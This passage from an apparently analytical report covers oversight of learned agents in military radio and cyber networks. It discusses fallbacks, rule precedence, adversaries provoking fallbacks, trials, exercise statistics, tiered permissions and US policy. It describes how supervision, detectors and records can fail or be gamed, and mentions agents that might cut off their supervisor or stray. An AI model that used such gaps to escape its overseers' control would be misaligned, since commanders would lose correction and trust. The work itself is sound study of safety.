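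Automatic rollback suits rare, critical changes. An agent that makes a change every second, with 20 seconds to confirm each one, would have 20 unconfirmed changes at once and no clear state to return to. Nodes that change channel together need the same deadline, or some will return to the old channel before others. Rollback also cannot hide a position that the enemy has already found, and the old channel may be jammed by the time the nodes return to it. The supervisor's station should confirm a change only after test messages have crossed the network in both directions, because a single reply from a neighbour is weak evidence that the whole network still works.

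Rules that make unhealthy nodes withdraw from the network also need a limit. If most nodes fail their own health checks at the same moment, a common cause is more likely than separate faults, and the nodes should keep carrying urgent traffic instead of withdrawing.

### Who prevails when safeguards disagree

The supervisor's commands, the rules and the detector's output can conflict, and nobody will have time to resolve a conflict during an attack, so the order of precedence should be set in advance. For a first deployment, a reasonable order is the rules, then the supervisor, then the detector, then the agent. The rules come first because people wrote them with time to think, while a supervisor in an emergency has seconds and may misread the screen. But the supervisor should be able to suspend certain rules through a separate, authenticated action, since a rule's author may not have foreseen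 a situation such as a patrol with wounded soldiers.

| Disagreement | What prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is quiet but the person orders the fallback | The person | Detectors miss failures in familiar conditions |
| The detector raises an alarm but the person wants the agent to continue | The person, for a limited time and within the rules | The person may know that the new conditions are harmless, but may later stop watching |
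| A rule blocks what the person orders | The rule, unless the person has authority to suspend it | A hurried order should not remove a limit by accident |
| A rule blocks what the fallback does | The rule | A power increase exposes a unit whichever controller chose it |
| The detector raises an alarm and the person is out of contact | The detector | Waiting would leave a doubtful agent in control |

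In the fourth case, which is easy to overlook, the fallback needs more power than the rules allow. If it needs 3 watts and the limit is 1, switching to it will cut the link, so engineers have to test the fallback with the rules in force.

An alarm can also be a sign that the assumptions behind the other safeguards are wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, trained a small drone to fly near the ground under a safety system based on a model of its movement. The system intervened if the model showed a danger, and also if the drone's behaviour began to contradict the model. When they switched on a fan that the model did not include, the drone backed away if the second check was active, but could hit the ground if it was not. By analogy, if the power limits rest on assumptions about the old kind of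 jammer, signs of a new kind should trigger tighter limits as well as the fallback.

Fisac and colleagues also argue that a safety system should return control to the learner as soon as possible. That suits a short, local fallback. After several fallbacks in a few minutes, or one that involved a critical decision, a person should decide whether to return control, because the cause may still be there. Service then waits until someone attends to it, as it did in the fail-safe state during Google's outage. A node out of contact could therefore regain routine authority automatically while its power limits stay in place.

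### An enemy who provokes the fallback

An enemy may prefer to face the fallback rather than the learned policy. Suppose the learned policy delivers 90 per cent of normal throughput under jamming and the fallback delivers 40 per cent. If 3 seconds of jamming trigger a fallback that lasts a minute, an enemy can hold the network at 40 per cent by transmitting 5 per cent of the time, which also makes the jammer harder to find. Because the fallback uses conventional, public methods, the enemy can predict which relay will carry the traffic and attack it next.

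The closest evidence comes from Conrad and colleagues, who included a hostile supervisor that steered the drone away from its goal and towards other aircraft. One second of hostile control caused 25 per cent of otherwise successful flights to fail later, and two seconds caused 30 per cent to fail. A brief intervention can therefore have lasting effects, though the attacker in this study took control directly rather than triggering a fallback.

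Removing the fallback would stop the enemy from provoking it, but the enemy could still exploit the agent's own weaknesses. In an invented example, a provoked fallback reduces performance by 50 points and the agent's worst failure reduces it by 80. If q is the probability that the enemy can find and cause that failure, the expected loss without a fallback is 80q points. With a fallback that the enemy can always provoke, the loss is 50 points, so the fallback is worth having only if q is above 62.5 per cent. If a better fallback reduces performance by only 20 points, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. The comparison leaves out failures that occur without an enemy's help, which strengthen the case for a fallback.

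Requiring more evidence before switching to the fallback makes it harder for an enemy to provoke a switch, but it also delays the response to real failures. Returning quickly to the learned policy shortens each provoked fallback, but the network may flip back and forth and repeatedly return control to a policy whose memory is out of date. If the nodes can handle a mix of learned and fallback routing, limiting the fallback to the affected nodes helps more, because the enemy then has to jam each area separately.

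Fallback behaviour is harder for an enemy to predict if nodes choose among several tested routes and channels in an order that depends on a shared secret key. The supervisor's console can use the same key to follow the sequence. Capturing one node may reveal the key, so the nodes need a way to replace it.

The fallback also does not have to replace the whole policy. As with lost contact, tighter power limits may be enough, and an enemy who triggers them gains much less than one who forces the entire network back to conventional routing.

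## Trials in simulators, on test networks and in training exercises

Safeguards that work separately can fail in combination, for example when a power limit stops the fallback from reaching the gateway. Trials can find such failures before an enemy does. A cautious programme starts where mistakes do little harm and moves on only when the agent and its safeguards pass the current stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop the programme |
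|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Common failures, and the worst cases that a search can find | Whether real radios behave like the simulated ones | The agent does worse than the existing method, or than no response at all |
| Digital twin | How the agent copes with a particular unit's terrain and traffic | Anything the twin leaves out, such as a new kind of jammer | The twin's predictions miss later measurements by more than an agreed margin |
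| Shadow mode | Forbidden proposals, false alarms and slow decisions on live data | What would have happened if the agent had acted | The agent keeps proposing dangerous actions in routine conditions |
| Test network | Whether commands, rules and the fallback work on real software or radios | How tired people and moving units would use them | A stop command or the fallback fails |
| Exercise | How people, agents and a live opponent affect each other | Rare failures, and methods the enemy has kept secret | Supervisors miss too many errors, or urgent messages fail more often than under human management |
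| Limited live use | Faults that appear over months of ordinary work | Behaviour under attacks that have not happened yet | Anyone loses control of the agent, even briefly |

After stopping a trial, the team can return to an earlier stage, find and fix the cause, and repeat every test that the fix might affect.

Agents start in simulation partly because they need so much practice. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained their agents for 2 million simulated steps. Their test network allowed one step every 30 seconds, so the same training there would have taken almost two years.

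### What shadow mode can measure

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data, but the system logs its proposed actions instead of sending them to the radios. If Ray's 20 agents each proposed one action a second for ten hours, the log would contain 720,000 actions. If 360 of those broke a power limit, that would be about one violation every 100 seconds across all the agents. The team could also measure how often the detector raises false alarms on real radios and how long runs of false alarms last. Supervisors could practise stopping bad proposals without putting a unit at risk.

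The log cannot show what would have happened if the agent's proposals had been carried out. Suppose the agent proposes raising a node's power to overcome a jammer. The controller in charge does not raise it, packet losses continue, and the agent repeats the proposal every second. After a minute the log contains 60 proposals, although a single increase might have solved the problem or led the enemy to the node. The agent also sees only the situations that the other controller creates. If the agent would have moved traffic to a different relay, the team never finds out how it would have handled congestion there.

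Agreement with the existing controller is a poor measure of quality. An agent that agrees 99 per cent of the time still differs 7,200 times in that log, and those differences include both improvements and mistakes. Specialists could judge a random sample of the differences, and all the critical decisions, without knowing which controller made each choice.

A log of blocked actions can also be misleading. *ARENA* (2026), a design for testing whether cyber defences work in different environments, points out that a rule engine can reject an unsafe action without revealing whether the agent has become worse at detecting attacks. The design keeps the attacker's aim the same while varying the network, and measures safety and usefulness separately.

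### A trial on the Swedish cyber range

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between a simulator and the real task into errors in how the simulator represents the network and errors in how it represents what the agent can observe and do. An agent can do well in training by exploiting either kind of error.

Nyberg and colleagues measured the effect of this gap in trials on Crate, a system of virtual networks that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for cyber exercises. Their network had no radio links, and its 37 machines handled maintenance, purchasing and pay. In each two-hour episode, an automated attacker tried to take over machines. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

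The trial compared two learned agents, a hand-written rule that responded to every alert, and a defender that did nothing. The learned agents had the same design, but only one was trained with false and missing alerts. Over 134 episodes, the researchers randomly varied the defender, the attacker's strategy, the machines present, and whether simulated employees were using the network. Five people with experience analysing logs also took the defender's role.

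The score added the damage from the attack to a penalty for the services that the defender interrupted, so lower scores are better. The averages below are for episodes with simulated employees. The direct attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server, while the exploratory one chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Damage, direct attacker | Lost service, direct attacker | Total, direct attacker | Total, exploratory attacker |
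|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts in training | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, faulty alerts in training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Of the two learned agents, only the one that had practised with faulty alerts did better than the hand-written rule on total cost. The other did worse than the rule against both attackers, with and without employees on the network. Nyberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the learned agents defended the network more efficiently overall than the rule.

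Training with faulty alerts reduced the total cost by 56 per cent against the direct attacker and 40 per cent against the exploratory one. During training, each possible attack step had a 1 per cent chance of a false alert. The rate on the test network was 3.3 per cent when employees were active, so training in the simulator was still too easy.

Doing nothing led to a lower total loss, counting both damage and lost service, than any of the three automated defenders against the direct attacker, and a lower loss than two of them against the exploratory one. The better of the learned agents prevented 1,228 points of damage from the direct attacker but caused 4,157 points of lost service. A point of damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much as a point of lost service for that trade to be worthwhile. A test that measured only damage would have ranked this agent above the human defenders,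 although their total loss was about half the agent's.

The human results are less certain because only three people faced the direct attacker and only two faced the exploratory one. They did best by avoiding false alarms. Their advantage against the exploratory attacker was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but five people are too few to show how well a typical military crew would do.

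Some features of the trial may have affected the scores. The defenders had no command to bring a machine back, so if they made a mistake in the first ten minutes, they lost service for the rest of the episode. The researchers counted a shutdown as soon as the agent sent the command, whether or not the command took effect. The agents had no access to the monitoring machines. This protected the experiment, but it meant the researchers could not test whether an agent would cut off its own supervisor. The trial did not include a supervisor, a detector or a fallback.

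The choice of attacker is another limitation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that results from simulated and virtual networks depend on the attackers and alert systems their designers chose. The Swedish trial used one attack tool with two settings, and changing the setting affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied.

### The British programme and its final demonstration

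The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme took learned defenders from simulators to physical equipment. Its aim was "'Full Auto' Cyber Defence" of military equipment. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the programme until March 2025. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that led the defenders' development, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research.

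By 2024 most of the programme's results still came from simulators. In an early test, a learned defender scored better than one that used expert-written rules in about half of cases, but it coped better with change. It adapted to an accidental fault in the network's configuration that the rules missed. When the researchers added new defensive actions, it soon learned to use them, while rewriting the rules would have taken too much work.

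Defenders trained on more network layouts also did better. Researchers trained them on 1, 5 or 20 simulated layouts and tested them on 20 new ones. A language model generated the layouts, which were meant to resemble tactical networks, and security specialists reviewed them for realism. The trained defenders had successfully protected networks of up to about 20 nodes. In a preliminary result, defenders trained on 9 nodes won 88.4 per cent of contests on a simulated 50-node network.

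The programme also tested the learned defender against a real attack on a physical test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. The defender blocked connections from the attacking machines to their targets, and the researchers considered its choices comparable to a human defender's. This was good evidence that the agent could act quickly on real equipment, but one successful defence is little evidence of how often it would fail.

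According to Frazer-Nash, BAE Systems trained new attackers to beat the winner of the CAGE 2 contest and found that the winner was "highly exploitable". Defenders became harder to exploit when they were later trained against a variety of such attackers. A field trial therefore needs an opponent who can study the agent and change tactics.

In the programme's last year, researchers installed learned defenders on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. They also put a defender on a drone system, and initial field trials showed that it could carry out its responses. One project planned to limit that defender's choices with "Rules of Engagement". Another was building a console from which military users could supervise agents at different levels of autonomy. A third planned to have human attackers run a five-day test.

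Frazer-Nash held the final demonstration days in Farnborough, planned for February 2025. The fullest public account of how the programme evaluated its agents is QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, from the company that served as independent evaluator. QinetiQ tested several agents in a simulator and moved the best one to a more realistic virtual network, both based on a military communication network. It judged them by whether users could still achieve their mission objectives, and made five comparisons:

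- how the network performed with no attack and no defender
- how much harm the attacks did
- how well the defender restored the network afterwards
- how much harm the defender did when there was no attack
- how well the defender coped with different scenarios

The fourth comparison would detect the problem that made doing nothing so competitive in the Swedish trial. The evaluation found differences between the simulator's configuration and the virtual network's, and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. But QinetiQ gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how well the agents did. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the work on the military control system a "world-first demonstration" and says that military users tried different modes of autonomy, but it gives no measurements either.

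In July 2025 Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a two-year contract for a successor, Autonomous Defensive Cyber. According to Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025), the project will turn earlier ideas into operational tools and focus on cyber situational awareness, which means helping people, and perhaps later people working with AI, to understand what is happening on a network. This is a more modest goal than fully automatic defence, but choosing it does not show that the learned defenders had failed.

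Fully autonomous defence remains a longer-term aim. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes it as the goal of this line of defence research. Dstl, Canada's defence department and the US research agency DARPA agreed in 2024 to collaborate on this research. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes a related programme to build realistic networks, train defenders on them and release the data as benchmarks. Bates and colleagues, whose research the British programme supported, argue that the duty to test an agent's performance and risks grows as test environments get closer to real operations.

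None of these trials combined a supervisor, overriding rules, a detector and a fallback on a jammed radio network. QinetiQ lists better teamwork between agents and human operators as future work.

### An exercise for Ray's network

Ray's proposal to compare agents with human-managed networks in training exercises leaves the design open. A sound exercise on the 20-node network could compare three arrangements:

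- people manage conventional routing with their usual tools
- the agents manage the network with all their safeguards on
- conventional routing runs with nobody adjusting it

The last arrangement is a baseline, like the defender that did nothing in the Swedish trial. If neither the people nor the agents improve on it, the unit does not need to use either.

The organisers could write 42 scripts, each for a 15-minute episode. Thirty would include jamming, sometimes of the supervisor's link and sometimes combined with a failed relay or a surge in traffic. The other 12 would be quiet, to reveal false alarms and unnecessary interventions. Running each script once under each arrangement would take 126 episodes, or about 31 hours, which would fit into six days.

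Trials with the agents and trials with conventional routing should run in random order. If the agents ran on a dry Monday and people managed the routing on a wet Tuesday, nobody could separate the effect of the agents from that of the weather. With two crews, each crew could work through every script only once, supervising the agents in half of the scripts and managing conventional routing in the other half. The jammer's operators should follow the script without knowing which arrangement is running, because they might otherwise try harder against one of them.

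The exercise also needs a team with direction-finding equipment to act as enemy listeners and record each node it locates. These records would measure the exposure that Ray's reward does not include. On a separate free-play day, the jammer's operators could learn from what they saw and try to trigger the fallback. Those results belong in a separate table because the arrangements would no longer face the same jamming.

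The supervisor should have the same powers as in the field, including the power to stop an action, tighten a limit or order the fallback. An exercise director should have an independent way to turn the agents off. Messages about real accidents should travel on a separate radio channel that the agents cannot access.

### Stop criteria and measurements

The organisers should agree on the stop criteria before the first episode. For example, the agents' part of the trial could end if:

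- a stop command fails to take effect within 5 seconds
- a node carries out an action that a rule forbids
- the fallback fails to start when the detector or the supervisor triggers it
- urgent messages fail for more than a minute in three of the first ten jamming episodes

Without fixed criteria, a team can explain away each failure and start counting again. Suppose the agents fail in one jamming episode out of ten. If the team restarts its count after every failure, it will reach 30 successes in a row after an average of about 226 episodes, even though the agents have not improved. Restarting makes sense after a real repair, but the team should report the earlier failures and test the repaired version from the beginning.

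Like approval rates, a count of interventions is of little use without a count of errors. After each episode, reviewers who did not take part should go through the log and mark the harmful actions. Suppose they find 12, and the supervisor stopped 9 of them along with 6 harmless actions. The supervisor then missed 3 of the 12 harmful actions (25 per cent), and 6 of the 15 interventions (40 per cent) were unnecessary.

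Recovery time could be measured from the start of the jamming until the network has delivered at least 90 per cent of urgent messages on time for 30 seconds. The results need to include episodes in which the network never recovers. Suppose the agents restore the network in 20 seconds in eight episodes and fail in two, while people take 60 seconds in all ten. Averaging only the successful episodes would make the agents look three times as good, though a commander might well prefer the slower method because it restores the network every time.

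An agent that rarely makes mistakes seldom tests its safeguards. If the agents make a dangerous choice in one episode out of ten, 30 episodes give the supervisor only about three chances to catch one. The organisers could therefore run some extra episodes with a deliberately faulty policy, such as one that raises power too readily. Richard and colleagues note that engineers have long introduced faults on purpose to see whether a system detects them and how far they spread. Each safeguard should also have its own log, because a rule that blocks every bad action could otherwise hide the fact that a detector never works.

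### What 30 clean episodes can show

Suppose all 30 jamming episodes with the agents pass without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰

For a failure rate of 5 per cent, this is 21 per cent, so 30 clean episodes would be unsurprising. For a rate of 10 per cent, it is about 4 per cent. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a 5 per cent chance. For n clean episodes, this limit is approximately:

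upper limit = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a controller completes n episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. At that rate, a unit that met jamming 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one failure. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean episodes, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

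A single failure raises the upper limit considerably. With one failure in 30 episodes, the observed rate is 3 per cent but the upper limit is about 15 per cent. Dividing the episodes among conditions also weakens the evidence. If the 30 episodes are split equally among three kinds of jammer, the upper limit for a kind with no failures is about 26 per cent.

The episodes are rarely fully independent. Five on the same day share the weather, the terrain and perhaps a badly fitted antenna. A common approximation for the number of independent episodes they are worth is:

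effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of episodes per day and r is the correlation between episodes on the same day. With 30 episodes, five a day and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 30 / 3 = 10, which is again consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. Spreading the six days of trials across different places therefore provides more evidence than holding them all in one place.

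Comparing two methods takes even more episodes. If people fail in 20 per cent of episodes and the agents in 10 per cent, a trial needs about 200 independent episodes with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An exercise of this size can find large differences and broken safeguards, but it cannot show that the agents are slightly safer. Simulators can easily run thousands of episodes, but 3,000 simulated episodes without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator.

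### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Even many clean episodes are useful only if the tested system behaves like the one in the field. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational data for commanders, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether established tests could support such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the tested system that the practices rely on.

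They cover command-and-control agents that plan, use tools and remember earlier work. They exclude classical machine learning, so the last column below extends their list to a learned radio controller whose policy stays fixed after training.

| What testers assume | How a planning agent can weaken it | A fixed radio controller |
|---|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It invents new plans as it works | Mostly holds for single actions, less well for sequences |
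| They know what kinds of input it will receive | It chooses its own sources | Holds for the list of measurements, but an enemy can push the values to extremes |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | It gains new tools and partners after approval | Holds until new radios or programs join |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Small differences grow over a long chain of steps | Holds better if the team resets any memory between trials |
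| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same | Holds better if the policy has no lasting memory, but the enemy can still change |
| The objective stays fixed | It reinterprets its goal or changes its priorities | Holds, though the reward may be wrong from the start |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents exchange messages that nobody specified | Weak, because nodes share channels and routes |
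| A person can control it | It is opaque, changeable and fast | Weak, because it makes too many choices to check |

A fixed radio controller is easier to test than a planning agent, but neither testing one node at a time nor putting a supervisor at the console is enough. A language-model agent that rewrites router configurations could weaken all eight assumptions.

Sorting actions into classes can also hide important differences between them. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before it advances. A tester who treats both as "reassignments" might check only the harmless one. Similarly, increasing transmit power behind a hill and increasing it in view of a listening post need separate tests.

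Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two language models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. Radio controllers fail in combination for different reasons, such as interference, but they also need to be tested in the complete network.

The review covers only public documents, so secret military tests may already deal with some of these problems. Richard and colleagues did not test any agents themselves, and inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods.

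### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Narrower claims could still be supported if the methods for making them mature, and several of these claims suit a radio controller.

The claim that the agents are safe in combat is too broad to test, so it has to be limited to a stated mission and conditions. An example is that a network of up to 20 nodes, in hilly country and against jammers below a stated power, delivers at least 95 per cent of warnings within 20 seconds. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues warn that the limits are harder to state for a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to create conditions outside them.

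Testers can judge the whole sequence of actions as well as the result. A warning may arrive on time only because a node transmitted at high power for 20 seconds, and a test that checks only delivery would count this as a success.

With a rule-based override in place, engineers can show that a node never exceeded 1 watt in a given area, provided its position reports were correct. This shows that the rule worked, but the agent it overrides could still be making poor choices.

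Tests can also show how much results vary. In the Swedish trial, when no employees were active, the better learned agent had an average cost of 7,779 against the exploratory attacker, with a standard deviation of 5,723. The average alone would not show a commander that some episodes went far worse than others. Variation can also hide the effect of a design change. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal differences between runs.

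Evidence can go out of date after a system enters service. One remedy that has been discussed is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and regularly feed it a sample of the live inputs. If a radio controller has a memory, differences between the actions of the live and frozen versions would show that the memory had changed the controller's behaviour. This comparison cannot show that the enemy has changed, because both versions would respond to a new jammer in the same outdated way. The results of an exercise should therefore expire under a stated condition, such as the first appearance of a jammer that the exercise did not include.

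## Who decides when an agent may act with less supervision

After a successful exercise, someone has to decide how much the agent may now do without asking. One decision for the whole agent would be too crude, because an agent that routes messages well may still be a poor judge of when to isolate a host. A commander can instead grant a separate permission for each kind of action, at one of five levels:

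1. Observe: the agent reads data and changes nothing.
2. Recommend: the agent proposes an action, and a person carries it out.
3. Act after approval: the agent waits for a person's consent (a human in the loop).
4. Act unless stopped: the agent goes ahead while a person watches (a human on the loop).
5. Act and report: the agent goes ahead, and people read the record later.

For Ray's network, a cautious first set of permissions might look like this:

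| Action | First permission | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting routine traffic | Act unless stopped | Act and report |
| Raising power out of the enemy's hearing, below the ceiling | Act unless stopped | Act and report |
| Raising power near a listening post | Recommend | Act after approval |
| Isolating an ordinary laptop | Act after approval | Act unless stopped |
| Isolating the command server | Recommend | Act after approval |
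| Disabling the command link | Recommend | None |

Nobody can watch 72,000 actions an hour, so in routing, "act unless stopped" can only mean that the supervisor can halt a pattern of bad choices.

Software outside the agent should enforce each level of supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A network agent limited only by doctrine and policy could exceed its permission after a single wrong setting.

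### How the safeguards grow

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes four levels of authority for language-model agents that help run civilian networks and computer services. Each level has its own requirements for evidence, checks and records.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence it must collect | Checks | Undoing and recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Observations linked to their sources | Removal of sensitive data, citations, rate limits | A record of its queries |
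| Analyst | Run diagnostic tools as well | Competing explanations and evidence against them | Rules for when to stop or call a person | A record that includes rejected explanations |
| Planner-executor | Draft changes and carry out approved, safe kinds | The exact change, its preconditions, its risk and a way to reverse it | Tests against policy and the network's requirements | Staged introduction, rollback plan, signed record |
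| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Constant monitoring and evidence of recovery | Strict limits, automatic rollback, regular audits | A signed log and reviews of repeated actions |

The copilot and analyst levels roughly correspond to observing and recommending, and the planner-executor level roughly corresponds to acting after approval. The closed-loop level covers both agents that act unless stopped and agents that act and report.

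An action may go ahead only if policy permits it, the required evidence supports it, and the network keeps its invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, every node must be able to reach the gateway, and no message may travel in a loop. The invariants should hold during a change as well as after it, so a new set of routes would fail if it created a loop for two seconds while only some nodes had switched.

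When a change needs approval, the reviewer receives the exact change, the results of the checks, a plan for trying it on a small part of the network, and the conditions for reversing it. The agent also has to ask for clarification if two changes pass every check but send some traffic along different paths, because this means the person's instruction was ambiguous.

The scheme is a proposed template that nobody has tested as a whole. The survey draws on 185 records and finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that search and diagnose. It finds much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act continuously, although permission for these actions needs the strongest evidence. A radio controller also could not assemble a file of evidence for every power setting it chooses, so its evidence would have to support a class of actions, such as changes of less than 1 watt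 in a stated area.

### Army Cyber Command's programme

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, is already deciding when agents on a live military network may act with less supervision. These cyber agents do work such as data engineering and network analysis, and the public accounts do not describe any that control radios.

The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, explained the process at an Army conference on 12 October 2026. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a task force set up in April trains the agents and has them practise in a sandbox isolated from the real network. People check the agents' work and retrain them between tasks, and have gradually let them work inside the Army's part of the defence department's network. The guardrails, or limits on what the agents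 may do, come from the experience of human operators, and the command intends to reduce them step by step. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do without intervention, and that the agents check in with a human team every day. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* adds that human commanders decide which operational risks the agents may handle.

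"All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Eubank said, so the programme is not yet an example of a human on the loop. Even "human-in-the-loop" may overstate the supervision, because a daily check-in does not require a person to approve each action beforehand, and the accounts do not explain how approvals work. If the agents act between check-ins without approval, their permission is closer to acting first and reporting afterwards.

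Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", but did not say how many tasks they had done, how many errors had been corrected or what criteria the board used for its decisions. He also said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That would be about 90 times as fast if the work was equally good and the two days included the time people spent checking it.

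The same command is planning offensive agents under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, quotes documents for potential contractors that describe agents autonomously finding and "neutralizing" targets. "Neutralizing" could mean disabling a target temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. Each needs its own permission because they differ so much in how easily they can be reversed. Abdullahi (2026), in *ECHOTRIBBLE*, also raises the question of containment, because an agent that strays could harm civilian networks.

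### Which American rules cover a network agent

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known US policy on military autonomy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input.

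However, the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an agent that chooses routes and power levels in a communication network, although this may be less clear if the agent is part of a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

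Even for weapons, the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 text also waives its special senior review for some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks. The waiver seems to cover a Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles, the kind of task in which supervision failed in 2003.

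Two broader texts apply to network control. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for AI capabilities in general to be "governable". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt.

| Text | Does it cover network control? | Human judgement | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
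| Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | Operators can deactivate functions |
| 2020 principles | Yes, as worded | Personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care | People can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | No stated level | Someone or something can monitor the system and correct it |

NSPM-11 requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit and does not require a person to take the action. A technician who reads a log the next morning and adjusts the software might satisfy it, even though an enemy in the earlier example needed only 15 seconds to locate a node.

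Another, more practical clause requires that no company be able to make material changes to a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should prevent a contractor from quietly installing a retrained policy.

The memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and it is unclear from public reports whether the department met the September deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He warned in the letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

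Congress has considered its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon, both with uncertain prospects. For a network agent, a less noticed order in NSPM-11 may matter more than the directive or the bills, because it calls for a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which are not limited to weapons.

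### The argument from a good record

Army Cyber Command's plan to reduce guardrails as agents learn relies on a natural argument: an agent that has worked well under supervision deserves less of it. The argument needs six premises:

1. The record shows what the agent would have done without its supervisors.
2. The record covers the actions and conditions for which the agent will receive more authority.
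3. The agent has not changed since it earned the record.
4. The enemy has not changed either.
5. The record is long enough to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.
6. The benefit of less supervision outweighs the harm from errors that supervisors would have caught.

Errors that supervisors correct without recording them undermine the first premise. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 firewall changes, of which 20 would do harm. Supervisors reject 12 of these, approve 7 after making unrecorded edits, and miss 1. A record of outcomes shows one harmful change in 2,000. Adding the rejections brings the count to 13, but the agent's true error rate is 20 in 2,000, 20 times the rate in the outcome record. The log therefore has to keep each original proposal beside the version the supervisor approved.

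Even a complete log doesn't show how an agent would have handled the cases that supervisors kept for themselves. If people take over whenever an attack looks complicated, the agent's good record will cover only simple attacks. Guardrails limit the record in a similar way, because an agent that has never had permission to isolate a server has had no chance to isolate the wrong one. None of Eubank's agents has strayed, which is encouraging about the agents and their current limits together, but is weaker evidence of how the agents would behave with looser limits.

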